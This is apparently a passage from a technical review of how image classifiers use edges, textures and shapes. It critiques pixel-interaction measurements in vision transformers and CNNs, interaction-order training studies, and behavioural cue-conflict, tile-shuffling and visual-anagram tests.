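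| Pair | Nearby | Far apart (a tenth as strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge and edge | 1 | 0.1 |
| Edge and background | 2 | 0.2 |
| Edge and foreground | 3 | 0.3 |
| Foreground and foreground | 9 | 0.9 |

Edge pixels interact most with the foreground, as in the preprint. On a graph, the strengths of the three kinds of pair that include an edge pixel also get closer as the distance grows, although edge-foreground pairs remain three times as strong as edge-edge pairs. Showing that edge pixels have a special relationship with the foreground would require comparing these pairs with pairs of foreground pixels at the same distance, but the preprint describes the experiment only for pairs with at least one edge pixel.

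Manhattan distance is also an imperfect control. For an edge pixel on a straight vertical outline, the other edge pixels at a Manhattan distance of 2 are two rows above and below it, at a straight-line distance of 2. Of the three foreground pixels at the same Manhattan distance, one is two columns away and the other two are diagonal neighbours, at a straight-line distance of about 1.4. The foreground pixels are therefore closer on average, which could raise their interactions with the edge pixel. On a diagonal outline, the other edge pixels are closer. However, the background side of a straight outline mirrors the foreground side, so the choice of distance can't explain why edge pixels interact more with the foreground than with the background.

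The ViT's patches complicate the comparison further. The preprint does not state its models' patch size, but a common setup enlarges the image to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into patches of 16 by 16, so each patch covers two by two pixels of the original MNIST digit. Adjacent pixels then share a patch about half the time, diagonal neighbours about a quarter of the time, and pixels two columns apart never. Pixels in the same patch enter the network together, but pixels in different patches can interact only after the patches exchange information. Some of the decline with distance may therefore come from the patch grid. Comparing pairs at the same distance within and across patches would show how much, but the team did not do this.

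The team calculated 95% confidence intervals for the second experiment by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data, with repeats, and measuring how much the average varies between samples. Thousands of pairs can come from a single image, and these pairs are not independent. If the team resampled pairs instead of whole images, the intervals are probably too narrow. The preprint does not state which they resampled.

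### Which pixels count as edges

All these results depend on how the team labelled the pixels, which the image section of the preprint does not explain. In MNIST, a bright stroke is easy to separate from the black background, but the team still had to decide how thick the edge is. If a stroke is three pixels wide and its outermost pixels count as edge, only a line one pixel wide remains as foreground.

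CIFAR-100 is harder because it gives each photograph a class but no outline of the object, so a person has to draw the outline or an algorithm has to find it. If an algorithm found the outlines from changes in brightness, the result would be about luminance edges rather than object boundaries. A result about object boundaries needs outlines that people have drawn or at least checked.

### The skunk that turns into a mouse

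The preprint's only worked example of a single pixel pair is in an appendix on reference values. The model correctly classifies a CIFAR-100 photograph as a skunk. Changing either of two particular pixels alone to the reference value changes the prediction to "mouse", but changing both gives "skunk" again.

The preprint gives the predictions without the scores, but invented scores can illustrate the calculation:

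| Picture | Skunk | Mouse | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 | 4 | Skunk |
| Only *A* replaced | 4 | 5 | Mouse |
| Only *B* replaced | 4 | 5 | Mouse |
| Both replaced | 5 | 4 | Skunk |

The second difference for "skunk" is 6 − 4 − 4 + 5 = +3, and for "mouse" it is 4 − 5 − 5 + 4 = −2. The vector (3, −2) has length √13, and the unchanged output (6, 4) has length √52. Dividing the first length by the second gives a scaled interaction of 0.5. If the effects had simply added up, replacing both pixels would have given a score of 2 for "skunk" and 6 for "mouse", a clearer mistake than the one caused by replacing either pixel alone.

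The four predictions are enough to show that the pixels interact, even without the real scores. Let *m* be the skunk score minus the mouse score. The predictions mean that *m* is positive for the unchanged picture, negative when only one pixel is replaced, and positive when both are. The second difference of *m* adds the two positive values and subtracts the two negative ones, so it is positive. The two pixels therefore interact in the score for "skunk", for "mouse" or for both.

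The team suggest that a single black pixel on the skunk's fur looks like an eye. This may explain why one replacement produces a mouse classification, but not why a second replacement undoes the effect, since a mouse has two eyes. The explanation also concerns the black dots, not the original pixels they replaced. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* notes that most earlier studies of interactions in CNNs also overwrote pixels with a base value, so the same problem could affect them.

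The reference value in this explanation is black, whereas the main experiments use the mean colour. The team tried both and report similar results, but they preferred the mean because it behaves more consistently across datasets. They rejected blurring because the replacement would then depend on the pixels around it.

However, at least part of the result depends on whether the reference value is black or the mean. With black, the interactions of MNIST's black background are exactly zero before standardisation, which is the lowest value the formula allows. Edge pixels then cannot have lower interactions than the background, although they do in the maps made with the mean.

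### Which other pixels were visible

The formula compares the full input with versions in which *A*, *B* or both are missing. As written, it measures each interaction once, with all other pixels visible, whereas the STII of Dhamdhere and colleagues averages over many contexts. The preprint uses the name STII but does not make clear whether the image experiments averaged over contexts.

The 2025 version only partly clears this up. Singhvi and colleagues now estimate Shapley values by sampling random orderings, so they do use many contexts for text and speech. But they first define φ(*A*) as the average amount that *A* adds to a context, which makes φ(∅) zero, and the interaction formula would then divide by zero. So φ must mean something else in the formula, presumably the output after removal.

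The choice of context affects both how to interpret the image results and how many network runs they need. With all other pixels visible, measuring the 8,586 neighbouring pairs in an MNIST image takes 9,371 runs: one for the full image, 784 with a single pixel removed and 8,586 with a pair removed. Sampling 100 contexts would take roughly 100 times as many.

The team's explanations require nearly the whole picture to be visible, because a changed pixel can blend into an edge, or look like an eye on a patch of fur, only if the edge or fur is there. In an average context of the true STII, about two thirds of the pixels, chosen at random, have already been replaced. Another grey pixel would be one of hundreds, with no clean outline to blend into. If the team did average over contexts, low interactions at edges would need a different explanation.

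### The 2025 version

The successor appeared in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The eleven-page paper has no appendix with the missing image results, though its conclusion still mentions object boundaries and pixels. Singhvi and colleagues do not explain the omission, but it is natural to drop image results from a paper for a language conference, so their absence is not a retraction.

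One of the findings on language, a comparison of autoregressive and masked language models, changed direction between the versions. An autoregressive model predicts the next word from the words before it, while a masked model fills in a blank using the words on both sides. *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, a forerunner that covers only language models, reports that masked models rely more on syntax, the grammatical structure of a sentence. The 2024 preprint reports the same result.

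In the 2025 version, Singhvi and colleagues found the reverse. They compared GPT-2, an autoregressive model, with BERT, a masked one, and measured how the interaction between two words varies with the number of grammatical links between them. They controlled for the words' distance from each other and from the predicted word. In GPT-2, every statistically significant correlation was negative, meaning that grammatically closer words interacted more. In BERT, some correlations were negative and others positive. The GPT-2 correlations are weak, ranging only from −0.05 to −0.09, where −1 would be a perfect negative relationship, although the abstract and introduction present the difference between the models as clear.

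The 2025 paper doesn't mention the reversal. This reversal doesn't show that the image result is wrong, since the image experiments used different models and inputs, and edge pixels have nothing to do with syntax. Other findings held in both versions, including that speech models had stronger interactions where a consonant meets a vowel than where two consonants meet, so the measure's results are not arbitrary.

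Still, the reversal is a reason for caution about the image results, because those experiments used the same kind of measure and nobody has published a recalculation of them. If the language finding reversed because the team changed how it sampled contexts, the same change could alter the image maps, whereas a cause specific to the choice of sentences or the statistical analysis of grammar would not affect them. Repeating the experiments on the same 200 images, once with all other pixels visible and once with sampled contexts, would show whether the image result depends on the choice of context.

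In the 2025 version, Singhvi and colleagues note that their analyses are correlational, and they recommend testing whether interactions have causal predictive power. This limitation applies equally to the images. One could move or erase an object's outline while leaving its surface alone, and check whether the interactions change as predicted.

### Measurements on CNNs and larger images

There is no known replication of the edge results on a CNN or on larger images. The closest measurement on a CNN is in the SmoothHess study by Torop and colleagues, who used a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They divided each picture into superpixels and mapped the interactions between one superpixel and all the others. In every example they show, the chosen superpixel had a strong positive interaction with a nearby superpixel that contained the object.

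This agrees loosely with the preprint, since nearness and the foreground seem to matter in both. But Torop and colleagues did not sort the superpixels into edge, foreground and background, and a superpixel that contains the object may include part of its outline. They also measured second derivatives, not the effect of removing pixels, and a low second derivative does not rule out a strong interaction. For this reason, Mehrotra and colleagues use second derivatives only to find interacting pixels, not to score them.

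For larger photographs, *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) reports interactions in DETR, a model that locates and names objects. The researchers tested 300 instances from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For each instance, they took the five patches that an explanation method ranked highest and calculated the second difference for all ten pairs, with the rest of the image blank. Their own method, VX-CODE, selected patches with a higher average interaction than competing methods. However, the test compares explanation methods, and the researchers did not record whether the strongly interacting patches lie on an outline or inside the object.

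## Training experiments that separate textures from shapes by interaction order

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained networks on data that required recognizing either textures or shapes, because measuring a finished network can't show which part of its training made an interaction strong or weak. They then compared the strength of the networks' interactions at each order, which is the number of visible context pixels. Their main study of this kind, *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* (2021), used ResNets, a family of CNNs.

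Later papers treat low order as a sign of local texture and higher orders as a sign of shape. The experiments only weakly support this, because order depends on how a network combines evidence, and a network can combine the evidence for either a texture or a shape in several ways.

### Strength and disentanglement

The *Taxonomy* measures interactions between the cells of a 32 by 32 grid. The strength at order *m* is the average absolute value of the order-*m* interactions over all pairs and images. To compare networks, the paper divides each strength by the network's average over all orders. A lower value at middle orders can therefore also mean that interactions at other orders grew stronger.

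The group uses a ratio called disentanglement to measure how far a pair's second differences agree in sign. Suppose a pair has second differences of +3 in one context and −1 in another. Their average is +1, so the strength is 1, and the disentanglement is |3 − 1|/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A pair with +1 in both contexts also has a strength of 1, but its disentanglement is 1.

The group interprets high disentanglement as a sign of features that consistently favour one class, such as a patch of yellow rape blossom. Middle orders were less disentangled than low orders only with standard filters. With 7 by 7 or 11 by 11 filters, higher orders were more disentangled, so the kind of feature found at a given order depends partly on the architecture.

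### Textures in 11, 66 and 231 categories

For the texture experiment, the group started with KTH-TIPS-2b, a set of photographs of 11 materials. Merging images from every pair of categories added 55 new categories, for a total of 66. Merging images from every three categories added another 165, for a total of 231. The group trained ResNets of 34, 50 and 101 layers on each of the three datasets. The more categories a network had to distinguish, the lower its relative interaction strength at middle orders.

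The group's explanation is that fine distinctions force a network to drop ambiguous combinations and keep only a few that separate similar textures. But the *Taxonomy* also describes middle orders as mainly capturing subtle differences between similar textures, so one might have expected them to grow as the task became finer.

The larger sets also differ from the original in ways other than fineness. A merged category combines materials, so the network has to recognise which textures occur together. The number of classes may also matter by itself, since the group reports that networks trained on more classes of objects had more high-order interactions. Texture may not be the cause in either case. A fairer test would hold the number of classes constant and vary only how similar the textures are.

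### Noise in textures and objects

In another experiment, the group trained ResNets on images with and without random noise and measured how much the relative interaction strength at each order changed. For shapes, they used the 30 largest categories of Caltech 101, a collection of object photographs, and for textures, the set of 66 categories. The strengths changed more for textures, which the group takes to mean that networks encode textures more flexibly than shapes.

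On their account, a network can recognise marble either from many small repeated details or from a few larger patches, and noise may make it switch between them. The network has fewer ways to recognise a bicycle, because it uses medium-sized parts such as the frame.

However, noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel damages fine surface detail more than a large outline. The texture networks may have changed more because they lost more information, not because they had more freedom in how to encode the rest. Comparing the two tasks at noise levels that cause the same loss of accuracy would help separate these explanations. The two tasks also differ in their images and number of classes.

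### Whole and partial bird heads

The bird-head experiment is better controlled. The researchers pasted bird heads onto pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. They trained some networks to distinguish whole heads from partial heads, and others to distinguish pictures with heads from pictures without any. The first task requires checking that the head is complete, while a beak or an eye is enough for the second. Networks trained on the first task had stronger high-order interactions than those trained on the second, and the results varied little when training started from different random weights.

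This is good evidence that a task that requires many parts at once raises high-order interactions. It is weaker evidence about shape, because a network could solve the task by checking for a beak, an eye and a crown in any arrangement. Testing for shape would require negative examples that have all the parts in the wrong places.

High-order interactions also have causes unrelated to shape. The group added faint noise to some training images and gave them random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising the images. In these images, interactions above about 80% of the maximum order contributed more to the classification than in normal images.

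### The merganser and the sea

The *Taxonomy* itself does not equate low order with texture. The group sorted ImageNet photographs twice, once by the strength of their interactions at 90% of the maximum order, and once by whether a texture-biased or a shape-biased network classified them confidently. All four combinations occurred:

| | Weak high-order interactions | Strong high-order interactions |
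|---|---|---|
| Texture | Rape blossoms, stone walls | Red-breasted mergansers, black grouse |
| Shape | Mountain bikes, rocking chairs | Hourglasses, irons |

Hourglasses all have much the same rigid outline, so a network can learn it as a whole. A network can identify rapeseed from just a patch of its flowers.

The red-breasted merganser is a diving duck, usually photographed on open water. According to the group, the network classifies it from the bird and the surrounding sea together, and removing the sea hurts the classification. But the strength at 90% is an average over pairs of cells, regardless of which cells show bird or water. Showing that the bird and the sea interact would require calculating the second difference from four versions of the picture, with both, only the bird, only the sea, and neither.

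### What order measures

An invented example shows why textures often have low-order interactions, and why the connection is not reliable. Suppose ten patches of a picture belong to one feature, which can raise the score by 4. In one network, the score rises only if all ten are visible. In another, any one of them is enough. For two of the ten patches, the average second difference depends on how much of the rest of the picture is visible:

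| Share of other patches visible | All ten needed | Any one enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00 | −2.65 |
| 50% | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| 95% | +2.65 | 0.00 |

If all ten patches are needed, two of them interact only when the other eight are visible. When 95% of the picture is visible, the probability of this is about 0.95⁸, or 66%. If any one patch is enough, the two interact only when the other eight are all masked.

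Textures repeat, so one patch of grass can often replace another, and the interaction between them is low-order even if they are in opposite corners of the lawn. Shapes can be redundant too. If either wheel is enough to identify a bicycle, the interaction between the wheels is also low-order. But ten neighbouring patches that make up a small bird's head have a high-order interaction if the network needs them all.

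Order therefore doesn't measure the distance between two pixels or whether they lie on a boundary. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* that low, middle and high orders describe the same pair in different contexts, not different kinds of pair. The *Taxonomy* also found local edges among the low-order patterns, alongside colours and textures.

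### Why middle orders are weak

*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, from the same group, reports that networks have strong interactions at low and high orders but weak ones in between. The group divided each of 50 images into 16 by 16 patches and measured 200 pairs of patches per image, with 100 random contexts per order. In several CNNs, interactions were usually strong when less than 10% or more than 90% of the patches were visible, and weak at around 50%. Distance cannot explain the differences between orders, because the two patches in a pair were never more than two patches apart.

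The group's explanation concerns training. A network's output can be written as a weighted sum of its interactions at all orders, so each training step can be split into one part per order. For order *m*, that part is an average over all contexts of *m* patches, of which there are C(*n* − 2, *m*), the number of ways to choose *m* patches from *n* − 2. If the contexts pull the network's weights in independent random directions, most of the pulls cancel. The remaining learning strength is proportional to

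(*n* − *m* − 1) / √C(*n* − 2, *m*).

There are few possible contexts at the lowest and highest orders and far more in the middle, so according to the formula, a network learns middle-order interactions much more weakly.

With 256 patches, interactions at the middle order would be learned about 10³⁸ times more weakly than those at order zero, which is far too weak. To match the measured curves, the group replaced *n* with a smaller number, arguing that a network's internal features are redundant. If this number were 10, the ratio would be about 15. The fit is less impressive than it looks because the number is adjustable. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since two contexts of 127 patches that differ in only one patch are nearly the same picture.

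Part of the pattern may come from cancellation, because the group averaged second differences over contexts before taking the absolute value. The lowest and highest orders each have only one context, so nothing can cancel there. If the second differences were pure noise of the same size at every order, averaging 100 contexts would make the middle orders look about ten times weaker than the two extremes. This alone can't explain the high strengths at 5% and 95%, where there are many contexts, but the lower disentanglement at middle orders points to cancellation.

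*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) warns that a model may have no reference value that represents the absence of a feature, in which case interaction scores of this kind may be unsuitable. Masking patches with grey also creates an artificial luminance edge wherever a grey patch borders a visible one. A grid of 16 by 16 patches has 480 borders between neighbours, and about 240 of them are artificial edges when half the patches are visible, compared with about 46 when 5% or 95% are visible. Networks may have weak middle-order interactions simply because images with about half their patches visible contain the most artificial edges.

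### Networks trained to favour particular orders

The group also trained networks to favour low-, middle- or high-order interactions by adding a term to the training objective. They then compared accuracy when patches were masked at random with accuracy when only the area around the centre was masked. Networks that favoured high orders did much better when the centre was intact. Those that favoured low orders were about equally accurate with either mask on CIFAR-10, and did better with random masks on Tiny ImageNet. The group concluded that high-order interactions encode most of the structure of objects.

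This conclusion is partly circular, because the training directly favours the results of the test. To suppress low orders, the added term rewards the network for being uncertain about pictures in which a random half of the patches is visible, so the network should do badly on randomly masked pictures whether or not it has learned anything about structure. To suppress high orders, the term in effect rewards the network for ranking the classes in the same order for the full picture and for one in which a random 70% of the patches is visible, so the network should cope well with random masks. A test without masks, such as rearranging an object's parts, would be more informative.

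Accuracy on normal images hardly depended on interaction order. All four versions of VGG-16, a standard CNN, scored between 89.99% and 90.84% on CIFAR-10, including the normally trained one. Across three architectures and two datasets, the middle-order version was less accurate than the normal one in five of six comparisons, mostly by small margins.

### Interaction order in network design

Nevertheless, in *MogaNet*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) described middle-order interactions as more discriminative and designed a CNN to encourage them. Each block first applies a 5 by 5 filter. It then passes some of the results on unchanged, sends some through another 5 by 5 filter that reads every second position, and sends the rest through a 7 by 7 filter that reads every third position. The three routes cover areas 5, 13 and 23 positions across, and Li and colleagues label them low, middle and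 high order.

These labels refer to the distance a filter covers instead of the number of visible patches. The two don't always increase together. In one of the team's own comparisons, SLaK, a CNN with 51 by 51 filters, still had few middle-order interactions. Li and colleagues also link middle order to global shape, which they represent by averaging each feature over the whole image. Shuffling the features across the image would not change this average, because it contains no information about position.

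In a small version of MogaNet, replacing a plain 7 by 7 filter with the three routes raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.5% to 78.0%, and further changes raised it to 79.0%. MogaNet also had stronger middle-order interactions than the networks it was compared with. But combining several filter sizes could improve a network for other reasons, so these results do not show that middle-order interactions caused the gain.

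*Spatio-Temporal Multi-Order Interaction for Video Recognition* (Nguetche, Hollard and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to video. It applies the same three labels to filters that cover short, medium and long stretches of time, and describes the low-order interactions of CNNs as local textures and edges in adjacent regions. Here too, "order" means distance, and edges are grouped with textures.

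### Interactions that carry over to new images

More recent work makes the case for middle orders less clear. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) picked ten random patches per image and split the network's output into the effects of groups of these patches. Some groups have an effect only when all their patches are visible, and others when at least one is. In this paper, "order" means the number of patches in a group.

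Cheng and colleagues tracked CNNs and a language model through training. While performance on training and test data improved together, the networks came to rely mainly on interactions within small groups. Once they began to overfit, fitting the training data at the expense of new data, most of the newly learned interactions involved medium-sized groups. The researchers conclude that most interactions that carry over to new images are small, and most that don't are medium-sized.

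The number of possible groups probably contributes to this. Ten patches form 252 groups of five but only ten groups of one, and the paper adds up the effects of all groups of the same size. Random effects would therefore also peak at middle sizes, which fits the idea that overfitting adds something like noise. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) compares interactions in training and test images directly and finds that the overlap falls steadily as order rises.

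These results don't strictly contradict MogaNet, because a group of five patches differs from a pair measured with half the picture visible. Deng and colleagues, who kept the older definition, found that the gap between training and test loss grew with order. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the gap was 0.396 in the low-order version, 0.507 with normal training and 0.614 in the high-order version. Middle orders have no advantage on new images under either definition.

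### Comparison with the edge measurements in ViTs

Unlike the edge measurements by Singhvi and colleagues, the training experiments deliberately change what the network has to learn. The bird-head result suggests that interactions depend on the task as well as on the picture. Because the two training sets contain different images, confirming this would require measuring both kinds of network on the same pictures of whole heads.

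The experiments also show that an interaction map should specify its order. Deng and colleagues found that middle-order interactions were also weak in five kinds of ViT, so this applies to the models in the edge study too. Singhvi and colleagues measured a mixture of all orders when they averaged over contexts and only the highest order when they didn't, and the same edge could have low interactions in one case and high interactions in the other.

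The interactions found at edges are low in size, which is separate from their order, the number of visible pixels. The finding that edge pixels interact weakly therefore doesn't imply that ViTs treat edges like textures or ignore shape.

The numbers from the CNN studies can't be compared with those from Singhvi and colleagues. The CNN studies used patches, which are too coarse to isolate an outline. In the coarser grid, each patch measures 14 by 14 pixels on an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224. The CNN studies also did not sort their pairs into edge, foreground and background, and they measured the score of the correct class, whereas Singhvi and colleagues combined the scores of all classes. The merganser example comes closest to comparing foreground with background, but it concerns a whole bird and the sea around it, not neighbouring pixels on either side of an outline.

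## Behavioural tests of whether classifiers rely on texture or shape

Behavioural tests change the texture or the shape in a picture and record which class the network chooses. They don't require measuring pixel interactions, so researchers have run them on many more models. Tests from 2018 and 2019 seemed to show that CNNs rely on texture where people rely on shape. Tests from 2025 suggest instead that the older CNNs depended on small local features, many of them contours, and that some newer models also use the arrangement of the whole object.

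### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and four CNNs pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. The CNNs were all trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

The team started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, from 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and bottle. They used only photographs that all four networks classified correctly. They then combined objects with textures using style transfer, an algorithm that adjusts an image's pixels until a network's features resemble those of the object photograph at each position, while the features' overall statistics, which ignore position, resemble those of the texture photograph. They made five images for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture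 category, or 1,280 in total, and excluded from the analysis the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then saw a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

Shape bias counts only the decisions that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions).

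Suppose a network labels 150 of the 1,200 conflict images by shape, 530 by texture and 520 as something else. Its shape bias ignores the 520 other answers and is 150/(150 + 530), or 22.1%. These counts are invented, but 22.1% is the published figure for ResNet-50. VGG-16 had a shape bias of 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%, compared with 95.9% for people.

A network's shape bias can rise without any improvement in recognising shapes. If retraining cut the invented network's texture decisions from 530 to 38 and left its shape decisions at 150, its shape bias would rise to 80%.

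Geirhos and colleagues also retrained ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. The textures no longer indicated the class, and the network's shape bias rose to 81%. They concluded that the texture bias came from the training data, since the architecture had stayed the same.

### BagNets

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks, called BagNets, that cannot use global shape. BagNets are ResNet-50s in which 1 by 1 filters replace most of the 3 by 3 filters, so each final unit receives input from only a small patch of the image. Each network calculates a score per class for every patch and averages these scores over the image, so the result doesn't depend on where the patches were.

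A network that classifies images from patches of 17 by 17 pixels had the correct class among its top five predictions for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about as often as AlexNet. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, this rose to 87.6%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Small patches therefore contain enough information to classify most of ImageNet, but this doesn't prove that ordinary CNNs use only small patches.

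Brendel and Bethge got more direct evidence about VGG-16 by scrambling photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm that roughly preserves the network's local features but not their positions. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found many of the scrambled pictures hard to recognise. The algorithm does not work for ResNets, so the result doesn't extend to them.

BagNets drew most of their evidence from around the shapes of objects and from parts such as eyes and legs, so the local features they used were often not textures. They recognised flamingos by the beak, and mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because of the rounded edges of green cucumber in the picture.

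### Objections to forced choice

The main challenge to the cue-conflict test came from Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that a forced choice measures which cue is more salient, not how much a network relies on each cue in normal pictures. The test also ignores colour and is hard to apply to satellite or medical images.

They also raise three problems with the pictures and the procedure. Style transfer carries over colours and pieces of contour along with the texture. This was almost unavoidable for man-made objects, since the "bottle texture" of Geirhos and colleagues was a photograph of many bottles side by side, each with its own outline. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows further examples in which the supposed texture cue contains recognisable shapes.

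Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture cue covers more of the picture than the object does. A CNN that adds up local evidence would favour texture for that reason alone. The icons that people clicked were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

The icons can't explain the networks' texture bias, because the networks were never shown them. They may not explain much of the human result either. Geirhos and colleagues told another group to ignore the shapes and click the texture category, and those people still showed a substantial shape bias, though they used the same icons.

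### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weaken one cue and measure how much accuracy remains, instead of setting cues against each other. They suppress global shape by cutting the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid. They reduce texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour, smoothing surfaces while preserving sharp edges. They remove colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

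Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. Each person saw only one version of each photograph and chose its category from a list of names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs. "Basic" and "modern" are two ways of training the same ResNet-50. The modern one trains for longer and distorts the images in more varied ways. ConvNeXt is a newer CNN design, and CLIP is a ViT trained to match images with captions.

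| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Every network lost the most accuracy under the 6 by 6 shuffle, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. The plain ViT behaved much like the modern ResNet-50, so exchanging information between distant patches does not by itself make a network less dependent on local shape. Modern training was not always enough to reduce this dependence either, since EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two other CNNs, kept only 24.0% and 21.7% of their accuracy when local shape was suppressed.

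The table's comparison between shape and texture is uneven. Burgert and colleagues checked their methods on 800 ImageNet photographs, using measures on which an unaltered picture scores 1. The bilateral filter removed about half of the measured texture, leaving a score of 0.52, while the 6 by 6 shuffle removed more than four fifths of the measured shape, leaving a score of 0.18. One would therefore expect a larger drop for shape even if both cues mattered equally to the networks.

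The shuffle also damages local features of every kind. On a picture 224 pixels wide, the tiles are about 37 pixels across. A 33-pixel window fits entirely inside a tile at 5 of 37 positions horizontally and 5 of 37 vertically, or about 2% of all positions. A BagNet-33 ignores the arrangement of its patches, but nearly every patch it reads would contain a cut. Fur or grass would still look much the same on both sides of a cut, so the large drop is evidence against the idea that CNNs need only fine textures. But the drop could come from damage to either small contours or coarse patterns such as a zebra's stripes.

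Cutting up a picture to shuffle it also adds artificial lines. As a control, Burgert and colleagues pasted the lines from a shuffled picture onto the intact one. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's score to 54%, while actual shuffling reduced it to 7%. The modern ResNet-50 scored 55% with the lines and 34% with shuffling, so greater tolerance of lines can't explain why modern training helped. A more likely reason is that such training often pastes or erases rectangles in the images, which gives the network practice in classifying from fragments.

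A ResNet-50 depended more on local shape than on texture in 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It relied unusually little on local shape for some, including zebras, stone walls and spider's webs.

### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-50s trained on five datasets from each of three fields. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and accuracy on the original images scores 1.

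In everyday photographs, suppressing shape reduced accuracy the most. In medical images, removing colour greatly reduced accuracy in most datasets, which makes sense for stained tissue and skin lesions. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which are already grey. Texture mattered moderately for tissue and blood cells but little for retinas and skin. In satellite and aerial images, smoothing the texture reduced accuracy in all five datasets, and colour also mattered. Fields and housing estates look like textures from above, so it is appropriate for a network to classify them by texture.

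Some of the difference between fields comes from training. The medical and satellite networks started from random weights, while the main results for photographs came from networks pretrained on ImageNet. Networks trained from scratch on photographs were more sensitive to the loss of texture and colour than pretrained ones. Pretraining on ImageNet made the satellite networks up to 20% less sensitive to that loss, but the broad differences between fields remained.

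### The case for a texture bias

The small losses under the bilateral filter are compatible with a strong texture bias, because a network may rely more on texture than shape but still classify correctly without it. Suppose texture adds 5 to the score of the correct class, shape adds 4, and the strongest other class scores 3. Either cue alone is enough for a correct classification, so suppressing one at a time causes no errors. In a cue-conflict image, the texture's class scores 5 and the shape's class scores 4, so the network always chooses the texture's class.

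A more drastic change of texture did cause large losses. The top-five accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 92.9% on ImageNet to 16.4% on Stylized-ImageNet, which uses style transfer to replace the original textures. The loss of the original textures can't account for the whole drop, because style transfer also distorts small contours and colours, and the new textures can mislead a network. But a network that recognised objects mainly by their outlines should have lost less accuracy.

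Geirhos and colleagues wrote that CNNs classify by "local textures instead of global object shapes", and acknowledged that a texture can contain small shapes. The results of Burgert and colleagues support this claim if "texture" covers any local feature. The evidence for a bias towards repeating surface patterns alone is much weaker, because the cue-conflict images mixed those patterns with pieces of contour. Both sets of experiments support the conclusion that older ImageNet-trained CNNs relied heavily on local features.

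Neither test gives much evidence about the use of global shape. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy after the 3 by 3 shuffle, presumably because a tile 75 pixels wide can show a whole head or wheel. A test of global shape has to keep the pieces the same and make the correct answer depend on how they are arranged.

### Rearranging the same pieces

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made such a test from pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, say, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. The team produced them with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, they combined the model's corrections for the two arrangements, so that the pieces gradually came to fit both.

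A network gets credit for a pair of pictures only if it classifies both correctly. With nine categories, random guessing gets 1 pair in 81 right, or 1.2%. A network can raise its shape bias by getting worse at recognising texture, but it cannot raise this score that way.

| Network | Pairs with both pictures correct |
|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on class labels | 23.6% |
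| DINOv2-B/14 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 77.8% |

The best of the 86 models approached human performance. The ViT trained on labels and SigLIP, which learned from images with captions, have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, at 76% and 75%, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model uses global shape. A model can do well without learning from language, as DINOv2 did after training on unlabelled images.

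The joins between pieces differ between the two arrangements, and a network could in theory use those local differences, though the BagNets' low scores suggest that they help little. Another problem is that the pictures imitate black paint on a grey background. A model that has seen few paintings may fail on both pictures of a pair for reasons unrelated to arrangement, and the models trained on captions have probably seen many more paintings than those trained on ImageNet.

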